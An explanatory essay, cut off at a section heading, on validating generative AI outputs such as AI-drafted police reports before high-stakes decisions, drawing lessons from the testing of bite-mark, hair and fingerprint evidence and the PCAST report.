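# Validating generative model outputs before high-stakes decisions: lessons from forensic science

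## Background: what forensic science learned about untested methods

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images, audio or other content instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. Chatbots are the best-known kind. Others draft police reports from audio of encounters, summarize patients' files for doctors, or produce sharp photographs from blurred ones.

Generative models can add detail that was never in the material a user gave them. A language model uses patterns learned from an enormous body of text to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Suppose the audio of a traffic stop mentions only "a car". Police reports usually give a colour and a make at that point, so a colour and a make are probable continuations, and the draft may read "a silver Honda" although nobody on the recording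 said so. Image models have a similar problem. Many different faces blur to the same smudge of a few dozen pixels, so the smudge isn't enough to identify the original face, and a model that sharpens it returns one of the many faces that fit.

The result is usually called hallucination, but *fabricated detail* is a more exact term. It means specific, plausible content that appears in an output without support from the input evidence. A fabricated detail may still be true. The car may really have been a silver Honda, but the input evidence did not support that detail, and a reader who has only the draft cannot tell that sentence from one based on the recording.

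All of this matters much more when someone relies on the output for a high-stakes decision than when the output is a birthday poem. Such decisions include arrests, criminal charges, convictions, bans from a venue or profession, and medical diagnoses. Mistakes in them harm a particular person and are hard to undo.

Courts faced a version of this problem decades before generative models existed. Forensic examiners gave juries specific, confident conclusions from methods whose accuracy nobody had properly measured. Many were feature-comparison methods, in which an examiner judges whether two patterns, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and one from a suspect, come from the same source. The problem became clearest in bite mark comparison and hair microscopy.

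### Bite marks

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes how examiners analyze bitemarks. An examiner first decides whether an injury is a human bite. If it is, the examiner photographs the mark or takes an impression of it, does the same for the suspect's teeth, and compares them. The examiner then excludes the suspect, fails to exclude the suspect, or calls the comparison inconclusive. The field had no well-defined standard for how much similarity was enough, so each examiner decided.

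Bite mark comparison persuaded people partly because its two premises sound like common sense: front teeth differ from person to person, and skin records the difference. It also appeared to have statistical support from a 1984 study, in which researchers measured 12 parameters on each of 397 bites in wax and put the chance of two bites agreeing on all of them at less than one in six trillion. The researchers assumed that the parameters vary independently, but they offered no evidence for this and never compared the bites with each other. A later team scanned 344 dental casts with a laser and compared them with each other. Under the 1984 model, the chance of finding even one five-tooth match in the collection was below one in a million, but the team found 32.

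Bite marks on skin are harder to analyze than teeth on a cast. Experimenters who pressed known teeth into living pigs and human cadavers found that skin stretched the marks inconsistently and in every direction. Examiners often could not agree on what such marks showed. The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies the dentists who do this work, showed photographs of 100 injuries to its own certified analysts, and 38 of them finished the exercise. The first question was whether each photograph showed enough to say if the injury was a human bite, and all 38 agreed on only 4 of the 100.

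Disagreement on that scale rules out high accuracy, since examiners who contradict each other cannot all be right. Measuring accuracy, however, requires *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the method under test. For bites, that means marks from known jaws. Researchers can then calculate a *false positive rate*, the share of cases with the true answer "no" in which the method returns "yes". PCAST found only a handful of experiments with ground truth. In one from 1975, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pig skin to the 24 volunteers who had made them. They got 28 percent wrong when the photographs were taken at the time of the bite, and 84 percent wrong when the marks were a day old. In a 2001 test, ten certified examiners had a mean false positive rate of 15.9 percent. In 2010, another group of certified examiners looked at bites from a jaw that was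 not among the three on offer, and attributed them to one of the three 17 percent of the time.

One in six is a bad rate for evidence in a criminal trial, and the 2001 design probably made the examiners look more accurate than they were. The true biter was among the candidates in eight of its ten tests, so picking the closest candidate usually gave the right answer. In casework, the biter may not be among the suspects.

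Reviewers disagree somewhat about how much of the method is still usable. The National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 study ordered by Congress, found no scientific basis for identifying one person from a bite but found it reasonable to assume that the method could sometimes rule a suspect out. PCAST was harsher seven years later, when it also had the skin-distortion experiments to consider. It rated the prospects of ever making bite-mark analysis valid as low and advised against spending much money on trying. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter of the manual that American federal judges consult on scientific evidence, describes bite-mark analysis as gradually receding, though litigants still offer it as proof in court.

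### Hair under the microscope

Hair comparison looked far more like laboratory science. In the procedure the National Academy of Sciences described, an examiner collects known hairs from the suspect, ideally 50 from five areas of the scalp, and sorts them along with the questioned hair by colour, length, thickness and form. The examiner then mounts the hairs on glass slides in a medium that bends light about as much as hair does, which makes the interior visible. Under the microscope, the examiner notes a dozen or more features, including how the pigment clumps, whether the central canal is continuous or broken, and what the tip looks like. If the questioned hair falls within the range of the known ones, the examiner reports an association.

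An association means only that the hair could have come from the suspect or from anyone else whose hair looks the same at that magnification. No accepted statistics exist on how many people that includes, and examiners had no uniform rule for how many features must agree.

In 1974 a Canadian examiner, B. D. Gaudette, and a co-author reported comparing 861 hairs from 100 people, about 370,000 pairs, and finding only nine pairs that the examiner could not tell apart. The Justice Department was still citing this in 2016 as evidence of a false positive rate below 1 in 40,000. As PCAST pointed out, the single examiner who did the work knew that every pair came from two different people. Someone who answers "different" every time gets a perfect score on a test like that. In 1990 two examiners repeated the test with pairs of hairs from the same head mixed in. They made no false matches, but of the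 15 same-head pairs, both examiners correctly matched only two.

In a smaller 1978 experiment by Gaudette, three trainees each received one hair and looked for its source among hairs from 100 people. They declared six matches, and three were wrong. Three errors in 300 comparisons is a false positive rate of about 1 percent, but half of the declared matches were false. A juror hears only about the declared match, so the second figure is the juror's risk of being misled. A method with a low false positive rate can still be wrong in a large share of its "yes" answers if it makes many comparisons for every true match.

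The marking of that experiment was also flawed. One trainee had made three of the errors. Gaudette and another experienced examiner later reviewed the trainee's two remaining wrong answers. Each ruled out one as distinguishable, but they ruled out different ones. The Justice Department's summary nonetheless recorded a single error for that trainee.

### DNA supplies the missing answers

Practitioners of hair microscopy and forensic dentistry could not have established from within their own fields whether their methods worked. The check came from DNA analysis, which was developed in molecular biology and had problems of its own at first. Lawyers and experts called it infallible when it reached the courts in the late 1980s. But in *People v. Castro*, a 1989 New York murder case, the independent experts on both sides agreed by the end of a 15-week pretrial hearing that the DNA evidence was unreliable,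 and the judge excluded it. The laboratories had no validated procedure for declaring a match or for calculating how often one would occur by chance. Scientists, many of them from outside forensics and with no stake in past convictions, then developed procedures that worked.

DNA testing allowed lawyers to reopen old cases in which biological evidence survived. PCAST reported that by 2016, DNA re-examination had led to the exoneration of 342 defendants, 20 of whom had been sentenced to death, and to the identification of 147 actual perpetrators. In many of these cases, a forensic expert had told the jury that hair, bites, bullets or shoe treads tied the defendant to the crime with a high degree of certainty. It is less clear how many of the convictions should be blamed on the forensic evidence, since juries usually hear other evidence too. Some forensic scientists have contested the share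 that exoneration advocates report. The National Academy of Sciences noted that even those critics accepted that faulty forensic science had sometimes helped to convict innocent people.

Exonerations are a poor sample for measuring error rates, because they include only cases that went wrong. In 2002, FBI scientists ran a fairer check. They took 170 hair comparisons that the FBI Laboratory had made in real cases and tested the same hairs for mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the maternal line and survives in hair shafts that hold little other DNA. Examiners had found the hairs microscopically indistinguishable in 80 of the comparisons. In 9 of those 80, or 11 percent, the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people.

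That 11 percent is the share of declared matches that were false. It is not a false positive rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many different-source pairs the examiners correctly told apart. The Justice Department made this point in a 2016 footnote. PCAST agreed that it was correct but called it misleading, because a court needs far more to know how often declared matches in casework are false. PCAST seems right, though the figure depends on the mix of cases a laboratory receives. The 11 percent is also closer to a minimum than an estimate. People with a common maternal ancestor can share mitochondrial DNA, and so can some strangers, so a hair that passed the DNA test could still have come from somebody else.

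The department also argued that associating a hair with someone who was not its source is a limitation of the science, not an error, because the examiner claimed only that the hair *could* have come from that person. PCAST called this disingenuous. When an expert tells a jury that a hair from the scene is indistinguishable from the defendant's, both the expert and the prosecutor mean the statement to carry weight. How much weight it deserves depends on the frequency that nobody had measured.

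In practice, many examiners had claimed more than that a hair "could have" come from a particular person. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI announced a review of testimony in more than 3,000 criminal cases involving hair microscopy, in consultation with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and a national association of defence lawyers. PCAST reports that, in the first results, FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95 percent of the cases where prosecutors used examiners' testimony to incriminate a defendant at trial. Of the 28 examiners who testified in the 328 cases, 26 had done so. Some stated or implied that the hair came from one person to the exclusion of all others. Some attached a probability to the match that no data supported. Others cited how many cases they had worked and how many matches they had made, as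 though these were test results.

The 95 percent figure measures how often examiners overstated their findings, not how often their matches were wrong, because the reviewers graded what examiners said and did not retest the hairs. Many of the associations may have been true. But nearly every examiner overstated findings, so a few rogue witnesses cannot explain the problem. In January 2016 a Massachusetts judge vacated George Perrot's conviction, partly because the FBI had acknowledged errors in the hair evidence.

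### How methods got to court without a test

The 2009 National Academy of Sciences study, which lawyers usually cite as the National Research Council report after the arm that produced it, explained why these methods went untested for so long. Crime laboratories had developed most of the techniques to help with the evidence in current cases, and research into their limits was never a priority. Many methods had developed "heuristically", meaning through observation, experience and reasoning, without experiments to establish how reliable they were.

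An untested method can be good enough for an investigation. A hair that looks like a suspect's gives detectives a reason to look harder at that suspect, and if the resemblance is a coincidence, other evidence may show it. But the same finding was then used as proof in court without anyone testing it first. The committee wrote that before DNA evidence arrived in 1986, no one had made a concerted effort to find out how reliable these methods were. Some practitioners thought that an expert who held up under cross-examination had shown the method to be sound.

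Institutions did little to correct this. There was little money for independent research. The Justice Department commissioned most of the studies that were done, and they were carried out by crime laboratories, nearly all of which had close ties to the prosecution. The committee concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently connect evidence to a specific person or source. Bite mark and firearm identifications, among others, were reaching juries "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing".

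The Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, set up a national commission on forensic science in 2013, and NIST added a standards-writing body in 2014. In September 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what else scientists could contribute. PCAST saw a need to define "scientific validity" for methods of this kind and to evaluate each method against that definition, since neither had been done. Its members reviewed more than 2,000 papers and consulted a panel that included nine current or former federal judges. Eric Lander, the geneticist who chaired the working group, had served unpaid on the Innocence Project's board since 2004, as PCAST disclosed. The members adopted the report unanimously, according to PCAST (2017), a follow-up that answered comments from practitioners and others. The report's core demand was to measure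 a method's accuracy, in tests that resemble its intended use, before anyone relies on it in court.

### Why casework cannot supply an error rate

Practitioners replied that they had used these methods for years, in thousands of cases, and that the methods worked. The National District Attorneys Association made a similar argument in its response to PCAST, suggesting that methods based on experience rather than science do not need validation studies. PCAST answered that it was unclear how else anyone could test whether such a method was valid. The National Academies recount this exchange for judges.

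Experience teaches people to judge accurately when they find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of rain sees the result the next day. A hair examiner who declares an association usually never learns whether it was correct, because nobody in the case has independent knowledge of whose hair it was. A thousand cases without feedback give the examiner practice and confidence, but they are not evidence of accuracy.

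A guilty verdict cannot confirm that a forensic match was right when the jury convicted partly because of that match. Researchers have still used verdicts as the correct answers. One study of whether dentists could tell adult bites from children's took its bites from 50 court cases and checked the dentists' answers against the verdicts. Another used three marks from criminal cases and presumed that the convicted defendants had made them. Some of those presumptions may well have been false.

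A colleague's agreement does not show that a conclusion is correct either. It shows that the procedure is repeatable, but two people who share training can make the same mistake. When colleagues disagree, experience is not enough to determine who is right. Researchers in Australia showed 15 forensic dentists photographs of six injuries. One dentist said of a picture, "I know from experience that that's teeth". Another, also citing experience, doubted it was a bite mark and said, "I've never seen anything like that." Opinions tended to vary most among the dentists with more than 20 years of experience.

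The FBI's 2002 hair study could check hair comparisons only because a more accurate method, DNA testing, became available and could be run on the same hairs. This was lucky in a way, because most old evidence has no DNA on it and most methods never get a more accurate successor to check them against. Otherwise, researchers have to create cases with known answers and measure how often the method gets them wrong.

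### How far the likeness goes

Generative models share the features that made hair and bite evidence dangerous. Their output is plausible, because training optimises for something close to plausibility. It also usually sounds confident, so a report may state the invented colour of a car as flatly as the recorded time of the stop. For most specific uses, the error rate is unknown. Developers publish scores on standard tests, but a score on general questions does not show how often a model adds unsupported details to the summary of a witness interview. Users rely on experience instead, but as in the crime laboratory, experience does not reveal errors that nobody checks for. An officer who has signed 500 AI drafts without checking them against the recordings may have had no complaints, but still does not know how often the drafts were wrong.

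Generative models are in one respect easier to validate than bite-mark comparison, because a laboratory can run thousands of cases with known answers through a model in a day, far more than a panel of dentists could examine in that time.

The main difference is that a generative model's errors are harder to count. A bite-mark examiner chooses among a few conclusions, so when testers know whose teeth made the mark, they can count each answer as right, wrong or inconclusive. A generative model writes free text, and one page of a draft police report may contain forty separate assertions, of which thirty-seven match the recording, one gets a street name slightly wrong, one attributes a remark to the wrong speaker, and one describes a weapon that nobody mentioned. The page may also leave out a sentence that would have cleared the suspect. A second run on the same recording may produce a different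 page. Before testers can report an error rate, they have to decide whether a page like this counts as one error, three or four, and out of how many chances.

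## What it means to validate a generative system

A well-tested breathalyser can still give a worthless reading if the officer skips the calibration. PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. *Foundational validity* is evidence from repeated tests that a method gives accurate results at a known error rate under stated conditions. *Validity as applied* is evidence that someone used the method properly in the case at hand, under conditions like those tested. PCAST was writing about forensic methods such as fingerprint and bullet comparison, but most of what it asked for also applies to software that writes text.

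### What PCAST asks for

Foundational validity requires a consistent procedure for picking out features, comparing them and deciding whether they match. It also requires several independent studies that measure the method's false positive rate and its *sensitivity*, the share of true matches that it finds. The measured accuracy need not be perfect, only high enough for the intended use. PCAST called a method repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result on the same samples, and reproducible if different examiners do. Consistency alone is not enough, because a report-writing tool that changed every "car" to "a silver Honda" would be repeatable but inaccurate.

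PCAST set conditions for the studies too. The samples should be as poor as those in real cases, since an error rate for clean, complete fingerprints has little bearing on a partial smear. Nobody in contact with the examiners should know the right answers. The researchers should fix their analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome and share their data. Separate groups should reach similar results. Testers of a generative tool can meet all of these conditions, although blinding takes another form because the model's training data, rather than the tester's behavior, could reveal the answers. That data may have included the test recordings or published transcripts of them.

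PCAST preferred "objective" methods to "subjective" ones. It called a method objective if every step was defined so precisely that a machine, or a person using almost no judgment, could carry it out. Testers can check such a method step by step. A language model is a machine, but nobody has written down the rule by which it puts one remark into a summary and leaves out another. In this respect it is more like the hair examiner than the DNA analyser. PCAST treated a subjective method as a black box inside the examiner's head and concluded that only a *black-box study* could validate it. Such a study sets realistic problems with known answers and scores only the conclusions. The same reasoning applies equally well to language models.

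For validity as applied, PCAST wanted evidence that the particular examiner can use the method reliably, and records complete enough for others to check that the examiner did so in this case. The examiner should also report the method's measured error rates, show that the test samples resembled the evidence, and claim nothing beyond what those results support. Evidence of ability comes from regular proficiency tests, which can be too easy. The president of the leading American testing firm told a federal commission meeting in 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community." Examiners can still do poorly. In a recent test of firearm examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case, the false positive rate was nearly 20 percent (Scurich and Albright, 2026, *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*).

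With a generative tool, the "examiner" is a person and a program working together. Validity as applied then means that the officer ran the tested version on a recording similar in quality to those in the study, and reviewed the draft as carefully as the study's officers did. Without a log of the version, the recording and the review, nobody can establish afterwards that any of these conditions was met.

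### The argument from experience

Prosecutors rejected PCAST's demand for such studies. *The National District Attorneys Association’s Slam* (2016) reports that the association first claimed, among other things, that investigators and lawyers on both sides reliably use the criticised methods every day. In a later letter to President Obama, the National District Attorneys Association (2016) argued more fully that feature comparison is "technical" or "specialized" knowledge, whether or not it is also science. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision ties reliability to scientific validity only for scientific evidence. The association argued that PCAST had called the methods a branch of measurement science in order to bring them under a standard that did not apply to them.

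In January 2021, the Justice Department asserted that forensic examiners compare patterns visually and do not measure them. Albright (2021), in *The US Department of Justice stumbles on visual perception*, replied that comparing patterns by eye is a form of measurement. The examiner's brain registers both patterns and estimates how similar they are, and the examiner declares a match if the similarity passes a threshold. A laboratory instrument works in much the same way but displays its numbers. The examiner's estimate and threshold stay hidden, so someone who hears "match" cannot tell whether the resemblance was strong or the threshold was low. If Albright is right, testing is more necessary because the measurement is hidden.

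The prosecutors may be right about which legal test applies, but that doesn't affect how often examiners are right. An examiner who attributes a bullet to a gun is either correct or mistaken, whether the skill is considered a science or a craft. After its report, PCAST invited comments and received 26 written responses. Many forensic organisations suggested that validity could be established without testing, through experience, training, certification, or studies showing that no two fingerprints are alike. None of them identified an alternative that would establish it. Fingerprint specialists on a federal standards panel compared their field to medicine, where doctors often treat patients based on experience. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that they may rely on hunches while an expert witness may not. Another difference, which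 PCAST did not mention, is that doctors often find out whether their patients recovered.

The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee's *Response to the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2016) still treats years of practice as a credential, introducing the panel as sixteen practitioners with "a combined 307 years" of forensic experience. The equivalent claim for a generative tool is that officers have used it for months without trouble.

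A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the unit's error rate was one in 11 million, because the unit had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years with only one known mistake. As PCAST noted, this calculation assumed that every error had come to light. The FBI's own later experiments pointed to an error rate of roughly one in several hundred.

A hypothetical example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose a police department has produced 10,000 AI summaries, 5 percent of them contain a serious false detail, and one in a thousand of those flawed summaries leads to a complaint. The department then has 500 flawed summaries and should expect 0.5 complaints on average. If complaints arise independently, the chance of receiving none is about 60 percent. With a tool that made a tenth as many errors, that chance would be about 95 percent. Since either tool would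 probably produce no complaints, their absence is weak evidence of which tool the department has.

Trouble-free use shows that the software runs, that officers tolerate it and that it doesn't fail in obvious ways. A department that keeps its recordings can learn more from that use, because the recordings are ground truth for what a witness said. The bite-mark dentists had no ground truth to check their work against. Someone can draw a random sample of old summaries, compare them with the recordings and count the errors. A department that cites its experience without doing this hasn't examined evidence it already has.

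### Four guidelines and one interview tool

*Scientific Guidelines for Evaluating the Validity of Forensic Feature-Comparison Methods* (Faigman, Scurich and Albright, 2023) takes a broader view of validity than PCAST. Inventions in medicine and engineering usually grow out of a basic discovery and a theory of how something works and fails, and are then tested to see whether they do what the theory predicts. Faigman, Scurich and Albright argue that most forensic methods have neither the theory nor the test results. They propose four guidelines, modeled on the Bradford Hill guidelines that epidemiologists use to judge whether one thing causes another. The four cover plausibility, research design, replication, and the step from group data to an individual case. Each could also be applied to a generative system, such as a tool that turns a recorded witness interview into a one-page summary.

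A method is plausible if there is a sound reason to expect it to work. The summary tool is fairly plausible, because the recording contains everything a good summary needs and language models have learned from huge amounts of text how people condense what others say. A tool that reconstructs a face from a few dozen pixels is much less plausible, because its input doesn't contain the answer. The same training that makes the summary tool plausible also suggests how it will fail. It should tend to add things that interviews of that kind usually contain, and to leave out or tone down odd remarks that don't fit, so testers should look most closely at unusual interviews. Developers don't have a theory precise enough to predict which sentence will be wrong.

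Sound research design requires that a study measure what it claims to measure and that its results hold outside the study. Suppose the developer measures the tool's accuracy by how closely its wording resembles a summary written by a person. A draft could turn "I didn't see a knife" into "I saw a knife" and still score well, because the two sentences share nearly all their words. The test might also use clear recordings of calm adults, while the department interviews frightened children through an interpreter. Even a correct score may then be a poor guide to how the tool performs on the department's cases.

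The guideline on replication requires that other people, ideally ones motivated to find the tool's faults, can repeat the test and get similar results. This can be harder with a commercial product than with an old forensic method such as hair comparison, where anyone with a microscope could repeat a study. Singh and Devi (2026) point out in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* that vendors may protect their algorithms as trade secrets, which restricts outside review. An outside team can still run a black-box study without the code if the vendor gives it access, but the vendor may have retired the tested version by the time the team has its recordings ready.

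The last guideline calls for a valid way to reason from group data to a single case, which is where people most often overreach. Suppose a good study finds that 4 percent of summaries contain an unsupported statement. That gives a prosecutor reason to be cautious about every summary, but it does not show whether the one in the file is among the 4 percent. A rate for similar recordings is more useful. If the rate is 1 percent for two speakers in a quiet room and 15 percent for four speakers at a roadside, the prosecutor should use the rate for the kind of recording in the case. That rate still describes a group, and the prosecutor can establish what this witness said only by checking the summary against the recording.

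Faigman and colleagues did not intend the guidelines as a checklist with a pass mark. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* likewise treats validity as a matter of degree, and describes laboratories and lawyers asking how much research is enough. Treating validity this way seems right for a method that has a body of studies. If a department has no study of its tool at all, it is easy to conclude that the tool has not been validated.

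### What a test result covers

All these criteria depend on a shared understanding of what "the method" is. Even for DNA analysis, PCAST had to define a method by the type of evidence, the complexity of the sample and the kind of conclusion, and its findings differed by sample. The evidence clearly supported analysis of samples from one person and simple mixtures, but supported analysis of complex mixtures only within a limited range. A study validates a method only for the kinds of problems it tested, and users of generative tools can move beyond those problems without noticing.

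A general-purpose model has no fixed task. The same chatbot may summarise an interview, translate a threatening message and suggest a motive, so an error rate is meaningful only for a specified task. Good results on summaries aren't evidence that the chatbot suggests motives reliably, and there may be no recording or document to check a suggested motive against.

Two officers working from the same recording are also using different procedures if one types "summarise this interview" and the other types "summarise the evidence that he had the knife", which presupposes that he had it. Many systems also have a setting, usually called temperature, that controls how often the software picks a less probable word. Lowering it makes the output more repeatable, but the most probable word can still be wrong.

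A supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight while the name and the screen stay the same, so a laboratory may not notice the change as it would notice a new examiner. Singh and Devi list changes in the model, its training data and its environment among the things that can alter an error rate. They also relay advice to treat forensic algorithms as instruments and to keep records of calibration, software version and use. An update may improve the tool, as suppliers usually intend, but the old test result no longer describes the tool in use, and someone has to repeat at least part of the test.

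Testers also need to adapt the false positive rate for free text. They can use yes-or-no questions, asking whether the recording supports each assertion in the summary and whether the summary includes each important statement in the recording. Unsupported assertions then correspond roughly to false matches, and omissions to missed ones. A single score for the whole page would not distinguish between these errors.

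A validation claim therefore has to specify the task, the input conditions, the version of the model, its settings (including the prompt) and what the user does with the output. A usable claim might cover version 4.2 of a tool, run on default settings with the department's standard prompt, to summarize English-language interviews of up to 40 minutes with two speakers in a quiet room. It would state that an officer replays the recording before signing the summary, and give the share of signed summaries that contained an unsupported statement. "The tool is 98 percent accurate" specifies none of this. What the user does with the output is the easiest item to leave out. If the officers in the study replayed the recordings and the officers on duty don't, the published figure was measured on a different procedure from the one in use.

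### Testing the system and checking the output

*Output verification* means checking a particular output against its source or by an independent procedure. It shows something different from a test of the system that made the output, and in some fields it makes that test almost unnecessary.

Suppose a share *e* of a tool's drafts are wrong. A checker lets a wrong draft through with probability *m* and a correct one with probability *a*. Among the drafts that pass, the share that are wrong is

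*em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)*a*).

If *m* is zero, this share is zero whatever *e* is, as long as some correct drafts get through. If *m* is 30 percent and the checker passes every correct draft, a generator that is wrong 10 percent of the time leaves errors in about 3 percent of the accepted drafts, and one that is wrong 50 percent of the time leaves errors in about 23 percent. With an imperfect checker, users need to know how good both the generator and the checker are.

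Computer-checked mathematics comes very close to *m* = 0. An AI model can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it. If the proof passes, nobody has to read all of it or know how often the model makes mistakes in mathematics. A high error rate makes the search for a proof longer and more expensive, but it cannot make a false theorem pass a sound checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intend, which is usually manageable because the statement tends to be much shorter than the proof.

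Most sciences have no such checker, but some have partial ones. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) describes how researchers get reliable results from models that sometimes invent things. One example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, but the model may still predict a compact fold for them. The developers added training examples in which another model had represented such stretches as loose loops. This greatly reduced the false folds but did not eliminate them.

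The developers also built in ways to catch the false folds that remain. AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures for each input and ranks them, based partly on chemistry and partly on the output of a separate part of the network trained to predict errors instead of structures. A candidate loses points if atoms from different chains overlap, and gains points for exposing more of the protein to its surroundings, as shapeless stretches tend to do. The user receives the top candidate with a confidence score for the neighbourhood of each atom, and a low score means the structure there may not be real. The developers tested the ranking and the scores on proteins outside the training data. Without that step, the confidence scores would be as untested as the structures they describe. Likewise, the developer of an interview tool that highlights "uncertain" sentences would have to show, on new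 recordings, that the highlighted sentences are wrong more often than the others.

Rathkopf's other example, a weather system called SEEDS, has no filter of this kind. It takes a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more, each a complete map of possible weather. A single map may be physically impossible, for instance because it combines temperatures and pressures that can't occur together, and the developers concede that they can't rule this out. But forecasters estimate the probability of an event such as a heatwave from the whole set, which typically has 512 maps. Impossible maps barely change the estimate, provided they are rare and don't all err in the same direction. The developers then corrected the probabilities for bias and checked them against past weather that they had held back from training.

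Rathkopf's reason for building all this around a model is that nobody can completely repair the model itself. Rathkopf claims that hallucinations can be neither eliminated nor traced to a parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts. Two arguments support the claim that they can't be eliminated from models that generate a whole image or structure at once, and Rathkopf refers to other researchers' work for language models. The first argument is that training data contain too little information. There are about 10^130 possible amino-acid sequences of length 100, and no training set could show what is real across more than a tiny fraction of them. The model has to extend its patterns into regions that the data barely constrain, and some of the extensions will be wrong. The second, geometric argument is that real examples form clusters, such as the distinct ways a hand can look, with gaps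 between them. Models learn a smoothed version of this arrangement, so they sometimes produce something from a gap, like a hand with six fingers.

Both arguments imply that such a model will very likely be wrong sometimes. Neither sets a minimum error rate, so developers can't properly cite them to excuse a high one. They also apply less directly to the interview tool, because everything that belongs in a summary is already in the recording, whereas a protein model must supply a structure that its input doesn't contain. A program that only copied sentences from an accurate transcript would invent nothing, though it could mislead by omission. Language models do add details to summaries, but a lack of information about what the witness said can't fully explain why.

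The claim about tracing errors to parameters is harder to fault, but it supports less than Rathkopf suggests. In an equation with a few constants, a scientist can often find the one responsible for a bad prediction, but in a large neural network it's unclear whether any single parameter stands for anything. Rathkopf concludes that there is no direct route from discovering an error to building a more reliable model, yet AlphaFold 3's developers seem to have found one. They noticed a pattern in the errors and greatly reduced them by changing the training data, without tracing them to any parameter. Still, inspecting a model's parameters cannot currently certify that its next output will be free of invented content, so the evidence has to come from testing outputs and from checks built around the model.

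Rathkopf stresses that those checks work only where scientists have mature, independent knowledge of the thing the model describes. Chemists know that two atoms can't occupy the same place, but no comparable law rules out a silver Honda in a police report. Software can reject a report that dates an arrest to February 30 or lists a number plate that no authority ever issued, but most fabricated details are possible. A filter for implausible statements is weak protection here, because the model already selects words for their probability.

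Averaging outputs, as SEEDS does, doesn't help much either. A department could generate ten summaries of one interview and keep only what most of them contain. This would remove some random errors, but drafts from one model share its biases. If the car in such reports is usually silver, several drafts may well wrongly describe it as silver. An arrest report also has no equivalent of the other 511 maps to dilute an error, and one false sentence about a weapon can matter more than everything else on the page.

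The recording is usually the best check an investigator has, but it covers only part of what people want to know. It can show that the witness said "he had a knife", but not whether there was a knife. If software has sharpened a face from a blurred image, there may be no better picture to compare it with, and if a chatbot proposes a motive, there is no source to check. Even when the recording settles the question, a person has to listen to it, often at the end of a shift and with a fluent draft already on the screen. That person also misses some errors, so testers have to measure *m* for tired officers too.

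## Measuring how often a system invents detail

American courts have routinely admitted fingerprint evidence since 1911, but the first study designed to measure how often examiners get it wrong appeared in 2011. By 2016, PCAST found only two such black-box studies. Anyone measuring how often a language model invents detail can copy much of these studies' design and learn from the long argument over how to count the results.

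### How the fingerprint studies worked

FBI scientists and outside collaborators ran the 2011 study. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, each with a latent print, the kind a finger leaves on an object, and a known print from a person. The same finger had made both prints in 520 pairs, and different people had made them in the other 224. To make those 224 pairs realistically hard, the researchers searched each latent print against a database of 58 million fingerprints and chose one of the closest hits. Police find suspects the same way, so similar lookalikes could mislead an examiner in a real case.

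Each of 169 examiners then classified 100 pairs as identifications, exclusions or inconclusive. They gave definite answers on different-source pairs 3,628 times, and 6 of those answers were false identifications, a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. On the same-source pairs, they found 92.5 percent of the matches.

Six errors is a small number, and another round of testing might have produced three or twelve. PCAST therefore put more weight on the *upper confidence bound*, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the test results. By convention this is a 95 percent bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a test would produce this few errors less than 5 percent of the time. For the FBI study the bound was 1 in 306.

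The Miami-Dade police completed the second study in 2014. Its different-source pairs should have been easier, because the researchers had not searched a large database for lookalikes. Even so, examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 definite answers, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers thought 35 of the 42 were probably clerical errors but could not be sure. Leaving those out gives 7 errors in 960 and an upper bound of 1 in 73. PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results, and wanted jurors to hear both studies' upper bounds, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. This may be unfair to the Miami examiners, but a wrong entry on a form can also send police to the wrong person. Testers can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand how to count clerical errors.

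A measured error rate can depend more on the choice of problems than on the choice of examiners. The National Academies describe a proficiency test in which 125 fingerprint agencies compared two pairs of very similar prints from different people. The false positive rates were 15.9 and 28.1 percent, at least about 100 times the FBI figure. Two hand-picked pairs cannot establish the error rate in ordinary casework, but they show how much it can rise when the comparisons are harder.

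Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, repeated the FBI exercise with 156 examiners and a newer, larger database, which turns up closer lookalikes. Examiners made false identifications on 0.2 percent of different-source pairs, so the larger database had not visibly raised the rate. One participant made most of those errors. Without that participant, the rate would have been about half as high, or lower. The 14,224 responses also drew on few sources, because the study's latent prints came from only 23 people, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

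Even the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, misinterpreted the 2011 result, saying that examiners who declared a match were wrong once in 1,000 times. As with the hair comparisons, this confuses the false positive rate with the share of declared matches that are false. In the 2025 study, the false positive rate was 0.2 percent, while roughly 1 percent of declared matches were false.

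### The dispute over "inconclusive"

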